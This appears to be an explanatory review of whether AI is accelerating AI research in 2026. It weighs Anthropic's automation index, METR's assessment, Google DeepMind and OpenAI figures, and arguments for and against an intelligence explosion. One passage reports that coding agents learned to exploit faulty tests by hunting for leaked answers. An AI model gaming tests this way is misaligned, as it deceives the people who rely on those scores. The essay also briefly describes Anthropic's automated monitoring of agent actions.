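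Tadepalli's model leaves this constraint out. It counts only the computing power that runs the automated researchers, so his 49% would be too high if experiments turned out to be the tighter limit. A training run can also last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and planning alone will not shorten it. Developers could keep improving one model through post-training, or find ways to train with less computation, but nobody knows how much either would help.

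### Weak returns to computing power

Thorstad's last objection is that rapid growth in computing has produced only modest growth in intelligence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

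That is a good reason to distrust anyone who infers an explosion in intelligence from a graph of hardware. We can infer less from it about the growth model, because whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. In chess's Elo ratings, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore making linear progress in its rating and exponential progress in its expected results. Chalmers conceded that his argument can be made to succeed or fail by rescaling intelligence. The growth model avoids this problem by measuring software by the amount of research it can do, but that doesn't directly measure how intelligent the software is.

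Thorstad is more persuasive on the evidence that Chalmers gave for proportionality. Chalmers observed that Alan Turing was only a fairly small step above an average person in design ability, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer than he was without inventing anything similar. One early example cannot support a claim about a long series of generations. The estimates of r are better evidence, although they too come from past research by people.

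### Whether research has a clear measure of success

A self-improving system also has to recognise which changes are improvements. Milton Mueller argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* that a machine can teach itself only where it has a clear measure of success. AlphaZero had one, because the rules of chess determine who has won. If research in general has no such measure, success at games is no guide to whether a machine could teach itself to do research.

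Chan and colleagues in effect reply that AI research takes place mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, so an agent can change a program, run it and soon find out whether the change helped. They think biology is a worse candidate because feedback there may be slower, noisier and more expensive. Mueller's condition thus gives a reason to expect AI research to be automated earlier than most other work, and to doubt that an explosion there would quickly spread to every field.

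A program can check whether a new AI method reaches the same test score with half the computation, but not whether the test measures anything worth having. If the score is faulty, a system can learn to exploit it, as coding agents did when they learned to hunt for leaked answers. A self-improving process with a faulty measure could accelerate just as the growth model describes while its models got better only at the test. To prevent that, people would have to keep inspecting and replacing the tests, and their work would again be one of the tasks that limit the speed of the whole process. They could hand over that job only once AI could design good evaluations by itself.

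## How far AI already speeds up AI research

Until 2026, outsiders had to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research from chess programs, public models and published research. That year, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released internal figures, and Anthropic let METR examine confidential data. Some of these figures measure how much of the work AI does, while others measure how fast models are improving. AI can do a very large share of a company's work without making its models improve any faster.

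### How much of the work AI does

Code is the easiest work to count. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Citing a securities filing, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports that the share was over 90% by September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

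Research did not go 45 times as fast. An engineer who can get a chart in a minute asks for charts she would once have done without, and the code for them counts toward the total. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what an earlier, eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implied for the speed of research, and a commenter on his post explained the difficulty. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, such as planning, then even instantaneous code could only double their output. So if output rose eightfold, either engineers are using quickly written code in place of some planning, which would speed up research, or much of the extra code needs little planning because it matters less. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him about which assumptions to make.

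In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents an index intended to cover research as a whole. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), devised by the research organisation Epoch AI.

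Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Work counted as led by Claude if it was graded AL4, meaning that Claude did most of the task from high-level instructions while people only supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5.

Having Claude grade Claude is an obvious weakness, though the bias could make the 26% either too high or too low. In Anthropic's earlier study of tool calls, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and the same mistake here would make the figure too low. The sampling is a more serious problem, because the index probably misses some of the work that is hardest to automate. For example, a conversation in a corridor about which project to abandon leaves no record in Slack.

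The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did everything else at the old pace, the formula for partly automated work would give only a 1.35-fold speed-up. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helped with most of the remaining work.

Supervised agents may be checked by people or by software, and Anthropic has automated much of this checking. Its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly 50 of those reach a human reviewer. These figures don't cover all human oversight, because staff also read the work of their own agents.

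### Whether Anthropic's models are improving faster

Anthropic surveyed its staff for its February risk report on how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) concluded that the answers were of little use as evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had found that people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

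METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Its main measure was the models' results on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

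Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

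METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Combined with the central figure of 1.9, this implies that the pace would have risen about 1.2-fold without AI, and that AI multiplied it by a further 1.6. Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

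AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower and concerned performance on well-specified tasks, where models were already strongest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't fully check how METR arrived at the 80% figure.

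Reasoning training is a good rival explanation for the speedup at Anthropic, whose models began improving roughly twice as fast in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models such as o1. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

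Epoch AI finds an acceleration in three of its four measures of AI capability and attributes it mainly to reasoning models, which supports part of this account. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is about what has happened since. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's line should have bent once and then stayed straight, whereas feedback from AI-made research should keep making it steeper. One year of noisy scores is too little data to tell which is happening.

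### Google DeepMind's steadier line

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI was writing most of the company's production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

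The remaining 12% at Google isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 26%, because Google counted changes to code while Anthropic counted research work of all kinds. A job that Claude did after an engineer gave it a high-level instruction could also count as AI-led at Anthropic, whereas Google might count the same instruction as steering.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The claim that AI helps build its successors is weaker than the claim that progress is speeding up.

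The two statements can both be true. Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that as progress gets harder, better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. AI could then be responsible for much of each year's gain even though the pace stayed the same. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to compare with the October figures, so the remark is weak evidence that anything had changed since then.

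### The record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November, Pachocki (2026) argues that the best way to follow progress in AI is to track how well base models predict text. The usual measure is loss, also called log-perplexity. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 90% gives 0.11. The model's loss is the average over the whole test text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

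overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and OpenAI kept it out of the training data.

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published models' loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

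Much of that sevenfold ratio comes from comparing 2026 with a period when progress mostly stalled, which is why the first line is so flat. GPT-4 came out within about a year of GPT-3.5 and had a loss 0.08 lower, a drop that would take roughly six months even at the new, faster rate. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2, released nearly three years after GPT-4, scored much the same on this measure.

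The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an ordinary explanation for the recovery. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 with a model codenamed Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company also had far more computing power than its last successful pretraining run had used, so it could quickly train several larger models. gw does not claim to know this happened but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on. It fits the timing well and doesn't require AI systems to have done the research. AI may still have helped to fix the problem, but the loss record isn't enough to tell whether it did.

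Better training data could also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improved data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for improvements to the models and training methods. The experiments were small, used public data, and covered a period that ended before OpenAI's acceleration. Still, they suggest a reason for caution, because adding more or better code to the training data would help a model most on a test made of code.

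The measurement itself is also in doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this, though the change came too early to explain a break in 2026. The test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that even a perfect measure of loss would miss a great deal because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their loss barely changed. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that capability among open models with the same loss still grew about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall.

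METR noted on 5 December that OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend but two broader indexes of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Until someone explains the gap, the steep fall in loss shows that OpenAI's pretraining recovered, but it is much weaker evidence that AI as a whole sped up sevenfold.

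### Whether AI can choose the experiments

Even if AI wrote all the code, people might still have to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that skill separately from coding. Claude Opus 5.5 received eight open-ended AI research tasks, in which it designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Its results were compared with the best attempt at each task by 24 human experts. To get equally far, the best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments as Opus 5.5.

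This result is relevant to the worry that millions of automated researchers would spend their time waiting for computers, because a laboratory that chooses its experiments twice as well gets the benefit of twice as many computers. Efficiency in the test had also doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend held, the best model began the period at roughly a quarter of the best human's efficiency and passed the best human within the year.

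But there were only eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the research problems. The recruited experts may also have done worse than a laboratory's own staff would on projects they had worked on for months. The efficiency figure measures the computing power used in the experiments. That is the right measure if experiments are the bottleneck, but it doesn't show whether the whole research process became more efficient.

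Anthropic showed models records of its own researchers' sessions up to a difficult point and compared each model's proposed next step with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time by April. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* notes that the sessions stopped just before the researcher took a wrong turn, so a model could beat a choice already known to be bad without having better judgment than the researcher in general. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number, provided both models faced the same kind of session.

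Anthropic cautioned in the same June report that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

### The work that people still do

Whether the feedback can keep strengthening depends partly on whether humans are doing a shrinking share of the research and partly on which parts they still do.

| Measurement | Is the human share shrinking? | What people still contribute |
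|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automation index | Yes: AI-led work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months | High-level instructions and supervision, and a larger part in the other 74% |
| Google DeepMind's code changes | Unclear: 88% needed a person, but that is a single figure | Steering and some of the coding |
| TasteVal | Yes, for choosing experiments | The research problem |
| Anthropic's next-step test | Probably, for decisions within a project | The choice of project |
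| METR's test of designing evaluations | No sign of it: staff found none of the models' designs useful | Deciding what is worth measuring |

Together, these make it fairly clear that the human share was shrinking at Anthropic during 2026. The evidence for the whole industry is weaker because Google published no earlier figure to compare with its 88%.

People still do more than choose goals and judge results. Most of Anthropic's work was still below AL4, and it is hard to believe that 88% of Google's code changes involved a deep question about what to pursue. Much of the work left to people is probably ordinary engineering that agents do unreliably. This engineering is the work most likely to be automated soon, because a program can often check whether it was done properly.

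Choosing goals and judging results may be the work left for people once AI can do the rest of the research. TasteVal is evidence against the view that all research judgment will stay with humans, since many people would have called choosing experiments a matter of taste. But a model choosing an experiment already has a question to answer and soon gets a result, while someone designing an evaluation has to decide what the field should care about and may not learn for years whether they chose well. That difference may explain why the models failed METR's test.

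### How the two sides read the figures

People who expect an intelligence explosion think one is starting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's index and projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with full automation plausibly close by the end of that year.

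The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the share of AI-led work was exactly 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, adding another 25 percentage points every six months gives 51% in February 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds (here, the ratio of AI-led work to all other work) grow by a constant factor over each period. On these figures, the odds grew about 35-fold in six months, and another 35-fold increase would bring the share to 92% by February 2027. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest.

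Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but calculates that this feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, a loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another of equal size. If each leads to one only a fifth as large, the loop gives research a boost but then fades, and the gains add up to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25 times the original improvement. If each leads to one a tenth as large, the gains add up to about 1.11 times the original.

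Naam wrote in September that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, seriously challenges the view that progress has not accelerated at all. It poses less of a challenge to his calculation, because a doubling of the pace shows how much AI helps now, while the argument for an explosion depends on how much more each further improvement will help. To measure that, METR would have to observe several successive rounds of improvement, and Anthropic's data cover about one year of faster progress.

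Some of the gains may also depend on growth in computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Such a technique looks like better software, but most of its value appears only as companies build bigger computers, and a software-only explosion would have to happen without them. Davidson thinks this only slightly weakens the case for an explosion, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, during which their computers don't grow much. He is guessing about their internal practices, and he asks them to publish the data.

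AI companies can have reasons to publish either a higher or a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its product is building the next one. Its chief executive had also called for the industry to slow down, and fast progress makes that appeal more urgent. But in its risk reports Anthropic had to argue that existing models were safe, which favours a lower figure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review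 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's publication of its loss record is more credible because it gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. But OpenAI was also proposing loss as a basis for shared safety standards, and a limit on loss alone would leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. Google's report of steady progress could help it reassure regulators, and Kavukcuoglu's later remark could help promote a new model. METR's estimate of a doubling is the least exposed to such motives because METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, although Anthropic decided which supporting evidence to make public.
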